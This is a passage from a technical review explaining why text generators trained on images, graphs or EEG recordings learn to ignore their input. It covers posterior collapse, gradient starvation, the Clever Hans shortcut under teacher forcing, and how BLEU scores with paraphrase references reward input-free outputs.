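The chain rule for mutual information splits the gap into one term per token:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(X;Y_t \mid Y_{<t}).$$

Each term is the average number of bits the input saves at position $t$ when the model already has the correct earlier words, as it does under teacher forcing. *MIRL* (2026) uses the same term for image descriptions, with a question added, and averages it over the tokens. If the image contributes the same total number of bits, this average falls as the description gets longer.

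In the two-topic example, if the first word always reveals the topic, the first term is 1 bit. The other nineteen are zero because, once the model has the correct first word, the input doesn't help it predict the rest of the sentence.

The clues are usually less decisive. Suppose 90% of biographies begin with "He" but only 10% of reviews do. Reading the input then lowers the expected loss by 0.53 bits at the first word. If the second word is an equally strong and separate clue, reading the input lowers the loss by another 0.21 bits there, which leaves 0.26 bits for the remaining eighteen words combined. Most of the reward for reading the input therefore comes at the start. If the model gets the first word wrong in training, the mistake adds to the loss once, and teacher forcing then supplies the right word. In free-running generation, the wrong word stays, and the rest of the sentence may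 follow from it.

Some details can't be inferred from the preceding text, so the input still helps the model predict them. For example, the start of a caption doesn't reveal how many stalls are in a market, so the photograph still helps predict the number. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, looked for words like this in answers to mathematics problems that depend on a picture. The answers came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text. At each token, they computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the image. The divergence was high for a few tokens and low for most. It was much higher for numbers and geometric terms than for less informative words.

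If both predictions matched the true distributions, the average of this divergence would equal the corresponding term in the chain rule. But a model trained on questions with images may predict badly when the image is missing. The measurements therefore show how sensitive this model is to the image, and only indirectly how many bits of information the image provides.

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, made a similar comparison on captions written by LLaVA, another model of this kind. The difference between predictions with and without the image shrank as a caption grew, much as in the older captioners. *CRoPS* (2026) also reports a steep decline. Favero and colleagues accept that the decline does no harm if the text already contains everything relevant. However, they found that LLaVA mentioned more non-existent objects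 later in its captions, which suggests that it sometimes relied on its own text when it should have used the image. But captions tend to start with the most obvious objects, so the later ones may just be harder to recognise.

### Inputs that never occur in training

The loss is an average over training data in which every question is paired with an image it is about, so it doesn't depend on how the model would respond to a blank image, or to a chest X-ray paired with a question about a bus. Two models that agree on all matching pairs have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs. This is the first half of Ahmed and colleagues' Proposition 2, and it needs no further assumptions.

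The second half does. The model must produce some answer when the image is missing, written $\varnothing$, and Ahmed and colleagues *suppose* that it averages over the images that usually accompany the question:

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \sum_v \hat{p}(v \mid q)\,p_\theta(a \mid q, v).$$

Here $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the model's learned estimate of how likely image $v$ is given question $q$. The model would then answer as if it had filled in a typical image. The loss doesn't require this, and a model could just as well produce gibberish. They then replace the average with the answer for the single most likely image. This further assumption holds only if nearly all the probability lies close to one image. In the town with 90% red buses, averaging gives "red" a probability of 90%, whereas the most likely photograph shows a red bus and gives "red" almost 100%.

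As evidence, they cite earlier findings that models tend to invent alarming diagnoses when asked about missing medical images. They argue that people collect images because something in them is noteworthy, so a typical image shows a problem. But the answers in the training data describe those same images, so a model that had learned only the label prior would also tend to give alarming diagnoses.

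The two explanations are hard to separate. If a model reads images perfectly and has the right $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$, the average of its predictions over that distribution equals $p(a \mid q)$, which is also the output of the best model that ignores images. A confident answer about a blank image therefore does not show whether the model uses real ones. The loss also does not determine how a model trained on EEG should respond to random numbers.

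As a remedy, Ahmed and colleagues add blank and wrong images to the training data and teach the model to decline them. Their proposition covers wrong images because a question can fail to fit an image. A captioner receives only a photograph, so there is no question that the photograph could fail to fit. If a tester swaps two of the town's photographs, each is still an ordinary input, and the training loss rewards a caption that fits the photograph the model receives.

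### Posterior collapse

A well-known failure in another kind of model looks much like input neglect. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) for text has an encoder that compresses a sentence $y$ into a short code $z$, and a decoder that reconstructs the sentence from the code. The encoder outputs a distribution over codes, $q(z \mid y)$, and the loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid y)}\big[-\log p(y \mid z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

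The first part is the usual loss for predicting the text. The second grows as $q(z \mid y)$ moves away from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, so it penalizes making the code depend on the sentence. In *posterior collapse*, the encoder produces $p(z)$ for every sentence and the decoder ignores the code.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, found that nearly all their straightforward training runs ended with the decoder ignoring the code. They could get the decoder to use the code by phasing in the penalty for using it and by hiding some of the previous words during training, but this helped little. On test sentences, the VAE had a loss of 101 (99 for the text and 2 for the code), compared with 100 for an ordinary language model. When they hid all the previous words, the language model's loss rose to 135 and the VAE's only to 125, of which 15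 was for the code. The code now lowered the loss on the text by 25, compared with 1 before. As with the later words of a caption, the code helped much less when the decoder could see the preceding words.

Bowman and colleagues blamed the difficulty of training. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that collapse can be the best solution even with perfect training. They imagine a sender who transmits the code first and then whatever the receiver still needs to reconstruct the sentence. The sender picks the code at random from $q(z \mid y)$, and this choice can carry a second message, so the sender gets some of the bits back. The average net length of the message equals the VAE's loss, and it is at least

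$$H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid y)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big)\big].$$

The second term penalizes an encoder that only approximates $p(z \mid y)$, the correct distribution of codes for a sentence. A strong enough decoder can reach $H(Y)$ without the code, by predicting each word from the ones before it. When the decoder ignores the code, the correct distribution is $p(z)$, which the encoder can match exactly, so the penalty disappears. Using the code could never bring the loss below $H(Y)$, and with an imperfect encoder it would raise the loss above $H(Y)$.

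VAEs and conditional text generators are alike in that a decoder that predicts well from earlier words has less to gain from anything else. They differ in whether the loss penalizes using that other information. A VAE makes its code from the sentence it has to reconstruct, so even with a perfect encoder, the second part of the loss adds back whatever the code saves on the text. A photograph or an EEG recording comes from outside, and the standard loss has no penalty for using it. The best possible VAE with a strong decoder therefore gains nothing from its code, whereas the best possible captioner gains the full $I(X;Y)$ from its photographs. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) describes a VAE that is closer to the captioner, because one part of its loss covers the code regardless of what the token-by-token or pixel-by-pixel decoder does, and the best decoder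 then always uses the code.

More recent theory identifies other causes of collapse. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that the code becomes useless when the variance that the decoder treats as noise exceeds the variance along the direction where the data vary most (the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix). *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) argues that collapse persists even in a linear model whose correct code distribution is easy to compute, so approximate encoders can't be the only cause. Neither result applies directly to a captioner, because both concern codes that the model has to create.

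Other parts of a captioner's training can still favor a model that ignores the input. For example, many developers add a penalty on large weights and stop training early to avoid overfitting. If the weights needed to read the input increase the penalty by more than reading the input reduces the loss on the text, a model that ignores the input has the lowest total loss. The penalty can outweigh a reduction of 1 bit in 60 much more easily than a reduction of 40.

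## Why does training settle on the prior before it learns the input?

Training can end before the model has learned to use the input, even when using it would lower the loss. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little. A pretrained decoder can reach the label prior quickly, because it already writes English and only has to shift towards the vocabulary, length and tone of the labels. To use the input, the encoder has to extract something informative and the decoder has to respond to it, and each of these changes depends on the other.

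### The gradient once the decoder matches the prior

At each position $t$ the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores, $o_t$, into probabilities, $p_t$. With natural logarithms, training pushes the scores in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial o_t} = e_{y_t} - p_t,$$

where $e_{y_t}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. This difference is the decoder's error signal. Suppose 90% of the town's buses are red but the decoder starts by giving "red" a probability of 20%. The error for "red" then averages +0.7, and the decoder can remove that average by raising one score for all photographs alike.

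The encoder's weights $\phi$ affect the loss only through the scores. Their update is therefore the error multiplied by $J_t = \partial o_t / \partial \phi$, which measures how sensitive the scores are to those weights. Now suppose the decoder has matched the label prior, so that $p_t = p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. Among all texts that share a prefix, $e_{y_t}$ averages to exactly this distribution, so the error averages to zero. If $\bar{J}_t$ is the average sensitivity over the inputs that occur with that prefix, the encoder's average update is

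$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_t^\top (e_{y_t} - p_t) \mid y_{<t}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(J_t - \bar{J}_t)^\top (e_{y_t} - p_t) \mid y_{<t}\big].$$

Subtracting $\bar{J}_t$ doesn't change the average gradient, because $\bar{J}_t$ is constant and the error it multiplies averages to zero. The average gradient is therefore a covariance, and the encoder gets a consistent gradient only to the extent that its effect on the scores varies with the correct text from input to input.

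A new encoder's output has only a small covariance with the decoder's error. Suppose the encoder turns each photograph into a single number $f$ with mean 0 and variance 1, $f$ has a correlation of 0.01 with the bus being red, and the decoder adds $wf$ to the score for "red". The decoder has matched the prior and gives "red" a probability of 0.9, so the error is +0.1 for a red bus and −0.9 for a green one. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. At $w = 0$ the average push on $w$ is therefore 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.003, while the push from a single photograph is typically about 0.3 in size. Averaging over about 10,000 photographs reduces the sampling error to 0.003, the same size as the average push. That is close to the number of recordings in Wang and Ji's largest training set.

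The decoder's weight on the input probably doesn't start at zero, and this makes matters worse. For small $w$, the expected loss changes by about

$$-0.003\,w + 0.045\,w^2,$$

where the second term is the cost of adding a nearly random number to the score. The loss is lowest at $w = 0.033$. If $w$ starts at 1, training pushes it down, so the decoder first learns to disregard the encoder. The encoder's own update is proportional to $w$ and therefore becomes about thirty times weaker.

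Training can eventually move past the prior in this example. As the correlation rises, so does the best value of $w$, which strengthens the encoder's update and raises the correlation further. But this growth starts very slowly. At a correlation of 0.01, the best $w$ lowers the loss by only 0.00007 bits out of 0.47, and the correlation has to double more than five times to reach 0.5. The loss would therefore stay flat for a long time before falling. These figures are only illustrative, since a real encoder produces thousands of numbers instead of one, but a developer who stops training during the flat stretch gets a model that has learned only the prior.

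An encoder whose output vectors are nearly identical also makes the input harder to learn. *Force without transmission* (2026) measured gradients in 18 networks whose vectors for different tokens had become almost the same. Hardly any of the task gradient reached the query and key weights, which determine how much weight attention gives each position. If every position holds the same vector, changing those weights does not change attention's output.

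Some developers freeze the decoder at first and train only the new module that feeds it. In *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a new module with 13.1 million weights passes image features to a pretrained language model with 1.04 billion, and the first phase of vision training updates only the new module. A frozen decoder can't learn to ignore its input, but the new module could still learn the prior by producing the same vectors for every image. Those vectors would act as a fixed prompt for text in the style of the labels.

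### Simple features and available features

Experiments on classifiers show that a network can fail to learn a useful feature even with enough data and capacity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. A single threshold on the simplest feature separates the two classes. On each of the other features, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

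To find out which features a trained network used, researchers shuffled the values of selected features among the examples and left the rest unchanged. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The same happened with images that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

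This *simplicity bias* can also reduce accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature was right at most 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, was always right. Networks of six sizes scored 94% to 95% and fell to 50% when Shah and colleagues randomised the simple feature. When trained on data without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations rely on partly artificial data, where features are easy to define. They define simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

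*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers trained classifiers on inputs with two features. They made a feature more available by amplifying it, and less available by passing it through layers of a random network. They then compared how much each classifier relied on the two features with how much the statistically best classifier would.

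When one feature was 90% predictive and another was 85% predictive but amplified 64 times, networks relied on the amplified feature more than they should have, and deeper networks did so more strongly. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image network favoured the circle when it was four times as large, even if its colour predicted the label less reliably. Linear models were nearly unbiased. In practice, though, availability isn't fully separable from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label.

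None of these experiments involved a text generator, but the distinction between availability and predictivity applies well to one. The preceding words are highly available to a pretrained decoder because it was pretrained to predict from them. A brain recording that reaches the decoder through a new encoder is barely available. The recording may also have little predictivity, and a model's failure doesn't show whether availability or predictivity was lacking.

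### Gradient starvation

When a network learns one feature quickly, that feature can also remove the error that the network would need to learn a slower one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, and studied it where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the theory for features of different strengths.

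Take a classifier with two features and labels of +1 and −1. The strong feature equals three times the label and the weak one equals the label, so either is sufficient. Logistic regression multiplies them by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. Both updates contain the same error factor, but the strong feature makes the update to $w_1$ three times as large. Starting from zero, $w_1$ is therefore always three times $w_2$, and the strong feature supplies nine tenths of the total score:

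$$3w_1 + w_2 = 9w_2 + w_2 = 10w_2.$$

When the classifier is 99% confident, the total is 4.6 and $w_2$ is only 0.46. The error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so $w_2$ grows fifty times more slowly than at the start. If the strong feature disappears, the classifier's confidence drops to 61%. Trained on the weak feature alone, it would have reached 99% with $w_2 = 4.6$.

*SCAP* (2026), which studies models that choose actions, derives the same nine-to-one split for squared error when a visual cue is three times as strong as another cue. The visual cue dominates even though the training error goes to zero. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' result that linear models are nearly unbiased. Their two features each carried some information of their own, so a linear model had one best weighting and could reach it. Here each feature repeats the other, so every weighting with the same total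 fits equally well.

Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in two-way classification with two coupled features of unequal strength, for very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training. In one experiment outside those assumptions, a network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% at testing, and deliberate label errors limited the accuracy possible from shape to 75%. Standard training gave 23.7% test accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. Colour was more reliable than shape in training, but that didn't justify ignoring shape. When they added a penalty on large scores, which prevents the error from vanishing, accuracy rose to 68.4% on the same coloured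 training data, although they tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions.

A standard network identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities with 94.6% accuracy overall but only 40.4% for blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training data. A version of the penalty raised accuracy for blond men to 83.2%, though this result, too, comes from classifiers rather than text generators.

Starvation occurs only when the error is small, which limits how much it can explain about text. If the words "outside the town" already give "hall" a probability of 0.9, the error is only 0.1, so the decoder learns little from a photograph that clearly shows the town hall. But after the decoder has learned that most buses are red, the error for each green bus is still −0.9. The decoder can still learn from this error to use information that only the photograph contains, though the weak and noisy covariance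 slows it down. Starvation mainly affects information that the preceding words duplicate, which matters once the decoder has to write those words itself.

### Greedy learning from two inputs

Similar competition occurs between whole inputs, such as video and sound. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) studies networks with one branch per input and connections that share information between the branches. It measures how much each branch gains from the other input by cutting these connections and recording the relative loss of accuracy, called the *conditional utilisation rate*. Suppose each branch scores 80% with the connections intact. If the first branch falls to 76% without them, the rate for the second input is 5%. If the second branch falls to 40%, the rate for the first input is 50%. A large difference between the two rates shows that the network relies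 mostly on one input.

The paper's *greedy learner hypothesis* is that a network trained on two inputs relies on whichever it learns from faster and underuses the other. In a generator, the preceding words would be the fast input and the photograph or recording the slow one. However, the paper's measure uses a classifier's accuracy, and a decoder differs from a second input branch because it produces the output and has had far more training than the encoder before the two are connected.

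### Evidence from models that read images

Ahmed and colleagues apply the idea of starvation to text generators, arguing that the text part of a vision-language model starts near its optimum and "starves the vision pathway of gradient". They say they test this across architectures. The comparison in their appendix reports how often ten models answered questions about blank or wrong images as if the images were the right ones, but it doesn't measure gradients.

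Nine of the models place image vectors in the same sequence as the words, and they showed this behaviour on 66.5% of such questions on average. The tenth, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, keeps images outside the sequence and reads them through separate attention layers. Its rate was 70.6%. Ahmed and colleagues' remedy lowered the rate by about four fifths in both designs. The behaviour therefore isn't peculiar to one design, though only one model represents the second. These results are little evidence for or against starvation, because the standard loss never determines how a model should respond to a blank or wrong image, whatever gradients its encoder received.

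Existing theory does not settle the question either. *Words or Vision* (2025), a study of whether vision-language models have "blind faith in text", analyses a simplified model that outputs a single number instead of text. To test the starvation account, researchers would have to record the encoder's gradient during training, separate its consistent part from the noise, and check whether the consistent part shrinks as the decoder approaches the label prior.

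### Small datasets and early stopping

The covariance argument concerns averages over unlimited data. With a few hundred labels, the encoder can also lower the training loss by memorising the pairs. Shah and colleagues and Pezeshki and colleagues both note that large networks can memorise even random labels. On new recordings, a memorised association is worse than none, because it makes the model confident about the wrong sentence.

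Many developers keep the version of the model with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. Suppose a model that has learned only the label prior has a validation loss of 60 bits per sentence. With further training, it learns something real about the input, which lowers the loss by 0.5 bits, but memorisation also makes it overconfident, which raises the loss by 3 bits. The validation loss is now 62.5 bits, so the developer keeps the earlier version, which does predict new sentences better but knows only the prior. Training for longer may not help either, because once the model has memorised every pair, the training error is close to zero and provides little signal for learning a general way of reading recordings.

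This sequence is a deduction, and it depends on memorisation being faster than genuine learning. With many recordings per sentence, or a signal that is easy to read, genuine learning could come first. The experiments on classifiers support only parts of the sequence. In their 95%-versus-100% experiment, Shah and colleagues searched over training settings and chose models by validation accuracy, yet every chosen model used only the simple feature. A network that used the complex features would have scored higher on validation, but no run produced one. Selection can therefore fail either because it rejects a model that has begun to read the input or because training never produces such a model.

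Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can help when the dominant feature is equally reliable in new data, because ignoring weaker features then protects a network from overfitting. The label prior is a dominant feature that stays reliable on the usual test set, where the sentences resemble those used in training, so a developer who checks only the loss would have reason to be satisfied with the model.

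### When pretraining helps

Pretraining often makes models better at using their input. The decoder's head start is therefore not the whole explanation, since on its own it should generally make them worse. For example, pretraining greatly improved T5's results on SQuAD, where the answers come from a passage that the model has to read. The passage is text, which T5 had already learned to use during pretraining.

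Vision-language models also respond to their images. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the right image with another from the same field, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a different answer to 86.8% of 500 questions. They caution that this shows sensitivity to the image rather than correct use of it, and a change in wording alone also counts as a different answer. In the same model family, the share of blank or wrong images that the model treated as valid fell from 45.0% at 7 billion weights to 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. Most of the fall came from blank images, which a model can recognise with very little reading of the image. The rate for wrong images from the same field changed much less (37.5%, 39.2% and 30.2%). Evidently, a bigger pretrained decoder doesn't have to neglect its input more.

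Pretraining gives no guarantee, however. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every image of a ten-class training set, using the same position and colour for all images in a class. A network trained on these images classified only 15.56% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after normal training. When it reached 90% training accuracy, its weights had also moved much less from their starting values than in normal training. Wu and colleagues suggest that gradient descent settles on the nearest solution that fits the training data.

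They then took a network already trained on the unaltered images and continued its training on the altered ones, and it learned the same shortcut. A normally trained network already classified 99.52% of the altered images correctly, so it started very close to a good solution, and distance from that solution can't easily explain the result on its own. The experiment used image classifiers, but it shows that further training can displace a skill the network already had.

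The estimate for the bus captioner suggests why pretraining has such different effects. The number of examples needed to detect a feature is roughly one divided by the square of its correlation with the text, so a correlation of 0.01 requires about 10,000 examples and a correlation of 0.5 requires about four. An image encoder that can already distinguish objects starts much closer to the second case. Wang and Ji combined a pretrained decoder with an untrained encoder and a weak signal, which is the least favourable arrangement. Training the same EEG encoder with a pretrained decoder and with an untrained one would show how much the decoder's head start contributes to the model ignoring its input. The comparison would need to measure the difference in loss between real and shuffled recordings, because the pretrained decoder would probably have a lower total loss just from writing better English.

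## How do teacher forcing and word-overlap scores hide the failure?

Teacher forcing gives the decoder the correct earlier words at each step. If those words make the next word easy to guess, the decoder can lower its training loss without learning to use the input. If researchers also use teacher forcing when they test the model, the correct words influence the output they score, which raises the score whether or not the model uses the input. A free-running test, where the model continues from its own earlier words, removes this help but doesn't fix what the model failed to learn in training.

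### The Clever Hans cheat

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task designed to isolate the problem in training. The input describes numbered nodes connected by arrows. Several paths lead out from one start node and never meet. The model receives the arrows in random order, followed by the start node and a goal, the last node on one of the paths. It has to write out the path from the start to the goal.

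Suppose the arrows are 8→5, 7→4, 2→8, 9→1, 7→2 and 4→9, the start is 7 and the goal is 5. The answer is 7, 2, 8, 5. The only decision is whether to go from 7 to 2 or to 4. Working backwards from the goal shows that 2 is correct, because 8 leads to 5, 2 leads to 8, and 7 leads to 2.

Under teacher forcing, the model can predict most of the answer without such a search. When it has to predict 8, it has already received the correct previous node, 2. Only one arrow leaves 2, so the model can find that arrow and copy the node it points to. It can get 5 from 8 in the same way. This method fails only at the first step, because two arrows leave 7.

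Once the model has learned the look-up, the later nodes produce almost no error, so it has to learn the whole backward search from the first step alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is very hard because getting only part of the search right doesn't help. After one wrong backward step, the model ends up at an arbitrary node, and its answer is no better than a guess. They call the look-up the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer.

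Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs and tested them, free-running, on new graphs of the same shape. The models found the right path 48.5% to 49.8% of the time with two paths of five nodes each, 19.1% to 20.2% with five paths, and 8.1% to 10.3% with ten. These rates are about what they would score by picking a path at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, right or wrong, the models followed the path from there correctly at least 95.9% of the time.

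This is partial neglect, because the models use the arrows but the goal seems to make no difference to their choice of path. With ten paths, knowing the goal reduces the uncertainty about the first node by $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduces the failure and explains that the model memorises the first nodes of the training graphs, then guesses on new graphs.

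Bachmann and Nagarajan made two changes to the training that helped. The first replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless token, which made the look-up impossible. GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model, then reached 99.0% with five paths and 97.8% with ten, but 0% with twenty paths or with paths of twenty nodes. The models trained from scratch failed on all but the simplest graphs. The second change had the models write the path backwards from the goal, so that looking up one arrow at a time was the correct method. All three models then scored at least 96% on graphs with up to ten paths.

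### Is the cheat the cause?

Later researchers agree that the models fail but disagree about why. The first node is hard to learn even without the look-up. To test whether learning the look-up makes it harder, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, where the look-up can't help, and it still scored at chance. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, got the same result with a smaller model. The harm therefore comes from the model using the look-up to predict the later nodes, because training on those nodes could otherwise have helped it learn the first.

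Frydenlund also found that the task became learnable with teacher forcing when each path's arrows stayed together and the question came before the graph. However, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) points out that this version has a loophole, because the model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

The 2025 paper has better evidence. In one experiment, the goal named in training could be any node on the path, but in testing it was always the last. The look-up still worked for every later node, yet models learned the task on small graphs. Frydenlund attributes this to the nearby goals, which require only a short backward search and so let the model learn the search in stages. On this account, the lack of easier steps blocks learning, and preventing the cheat is only one way to provide them. None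 of the methods in the paper worked well on larger graphs, and with training data and settings closer to the original, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict two tokens ahead as well as the next one. On graphs with two paths, these models reached 100% accuracy, while ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data they used. On graphs that branch at every step, where the look-up never determines the next node, ordinary training improved with more data, which fits the view that the cheat had been preventing learning. But predicting further ahead still worked better in most settings, so it must do more than remove the cheat. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), however, models trained to predict several tokens at once failed on graphs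 with five paths of length five, and only a model trained on the order of upcoming tokens succeeded.

In this artificial task, the previous node and the list of arrows fully determine the next node. The words of a caption constrain each other much more loosely, and Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation fails in the same way. Still, their result shows that teacher-forced training can produce a model that ignores a clear and decisive part of its input.

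A teacher-forced test would have hidden this failure. On graphs with ten paths, a model that has learned only the look-up finds the right path 10% of the time. If the test supplied the correct earlier nodes, the same model would predict one node correctly 10% of the time and the other three every time, for an average accuracy of 77.5% per node.

### One sentence under a teacher-forced test

The paper on DeWave, one of the EEG-to-text systems that later failed the noise comparison, states that its evaluation used teacher forcing to stop errors from accumulating. Zhang and colleagues point out that this turns decoding into a series of separate guesses, each made given the correct previous word.

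Jo and colleagues print the teacher-forced output of Wang and Ji's system for the film review "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one." The output looks like nonsense until it is lined up with the review token by token. (The first word is missing from the output, and "monsterous" appears to count as two tokens.)

| Last correct token supplied | Correct next token | Output |
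|---|---|---|
| It | 's | **'s** |
| 's | not | a |
| not | a | **a** |
| a | particularly | bad |
| particularly | good | **good** |
| good | film | movie |
| film | , | **,** |
| , | but | **but** |
| but | neither | it |
| neither | is | **is** |
| is | it | **it** |
| it | a | bad |
| a | monster | bad |
| monster | ous | . |
| ous | one | **one** |
| one | . | **.** |

Nine of the sixteen tokens are right. The version trained on noise gave the same output, so none of the nine required EEG. Several are easy to guess from grammar alone, such as "is it" after "but neither".

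Teacher forcing also keeps a wrong guess from affecting later ones. If the model guesses "bad" where the review has "particularly", it still receives "particularly" and correctly continues with "good". Someone who reads only the finished output can't tell that the model was given the first half of the review when it guessed the second.

The model here makes one guess per token of the review, so its output is about as long as the review and avoids BLEU's penalty for short text. *EEGHyena2* notes that supplying only the first word or the right length can raise word overlap without any EEG.

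### Points without any input

Free-running scores are harder to inflate, but a model can still earn points on them without using its input. Take a model that writes "He was also a member of the Royal Family" for every recording. BLEU-1 is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, multiplied by $e^{1-r/c}$ if the output's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$. These are the scores of that one sentence against three sentences from ZuCo:

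| Reference | Shared words | Share of the output | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He also was awarded the Presidential Medal of Freedom. | he, was, also, of, the | 5/9 | 55.6 |
| He was then hired by the legal department of CBS subsidiary Columbia Records. | he, was, of, the | 4/9 | 28.5 |
| The cumulative effect of the movie is repulsive and depressing. | of, the | 2/9 | 19.9 |

BLEU pools the word-match counts across a whole test set. Here 11 of 27 words match, and the length penalty lowers the score to 34, even though the sentence gets nothing right about the medal, the job or the film. The sentence matches these references unusually well, so a full test set would give a lower score, but still well above zero.

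The floor is higher for some kinds of output than for others. A model that always writes the most common words benefits more from it than one that attempts a different sentence for each recording and gets the names wrong. This skews researchers' comparisons between models, whereas a floor shared by all of them would do little harm.

### SemKey, GLIM and a model that always writes the same sentence

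Wang and colleagues call this the "BLEU trap", and the clearest example is their comparison of three models run without teacher forcing: Wang and Ji's system, which is the oldest; GLIM, which was developed to work this way; and SemKey, which is Wang and colleagues' own model.

SemKey reuses GLIM's encoder, which receives the EEG together with labels for the reader and the dataset. Training pulls the encoder's vectors towards those that a frozen language model, Flan-T5, computes for the true sentence. SemKey adds four small networks that predict properties of the sentence from the EEG: its length, whether its tone is neutral, whether it is a film review or a factual statement, and how unpredictable its words are. These predictions go into a text prompt for Flan-T5's decoder, which also attends to the EEG vectors as it writes each token.

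Wang and colleagues say this design compels the decoder to use the EEG, but attention from the decoder to the encoder's output is a standard part of T5 and BART, and Wang and Ji's system ignored its input despite having it. SemKey's predictions are also less impressive than they look. It identifies the type of text with 83.5% accuracy, which Wang and colleagues compare with a chance level of 50%. In the ZuCo data that Jo and colleagues used, only about a quarter of the recordings were of film reviews. If SemKey's test set has a similar mix, a model that always answered "factual" would be right about 75% of the time.

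The table below gives BLEU-1 calculated twice, once with only the true sentence as a reference and once with paraphrases of it added. Self-BLEU measures how much each output overlaps with the model's other outputs. A score of 100 means all the outputs are identical, and the true sentences score 49. Content recall is the percentage of the reference's content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, that appear in the output.

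| Free-running model | BLEU-1, true sentence only | BLEU-1, with paraphrases | Retrieval against 1 other | Retrieval against 23 others | Self-BLEU | Content recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ji's system | 11.90 | 22.01 | 50.00% | 4.17% | 100 | 2.04% |
| GLIM | 7.84 | 26.32 | 66.83% | 10.74% | 90.86 | 1.24% |
| SemKey | 8.98 | 21.30 | 72.29% | 16.24% | 52.08 | 2.71% |

Wang and Ji's system wrote the same sentence for every recording, so its retrieval accuracy was exactly at chance, for example 25% with four candidates and 10% with ten. Yet it had the highest BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 of the three models when the true sentence was the only reference. A researcher choosing by BLEU alone would have picked the model whose output contained no information about the recording.

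### How paraphrases inflated the scores

GLIM introduced the paraphrases, and researchers use them in both training and scoring. Extra references are fairer in principle, because there are many correct ways to express a meaning, but these paraphrases follow a few patterns. Paraphrases of film reviews often begin with "The movie", and those of biographies with "He was". GLIM's outputs often begin the same way.

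Wang and colleagues give scores for individual sentences, so we can work out where the extra points come from. For the sentence "Taylor was born with dual British and American citizenship", GLIM wrote "He was a follower of Ronald Reagan." Against the true sentence, the output scores 10.7 because only "was" matches and it incurs a length penalty for being two words too short. With paraphrases, the score rises to 28.6. The length penalty no longer applies, and two of the seven words match, presumably because one paraphrase contains "He was".

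In another case, the brevity penalty accounts for the whole increase. GLIM wrote "The movie is surprisingly romanticized" for the review that calls a film's cumulative effect repulsive and depressing. Three of its five words match the ten-word original, for a score of 22.1. With paraphrases added as references, the score is 49.1, the same as for three matches against a six-word reference. Adding any short paraphrase therefore raises the score of a short, vague output, even if the paraphrase matches no more of the output's words.

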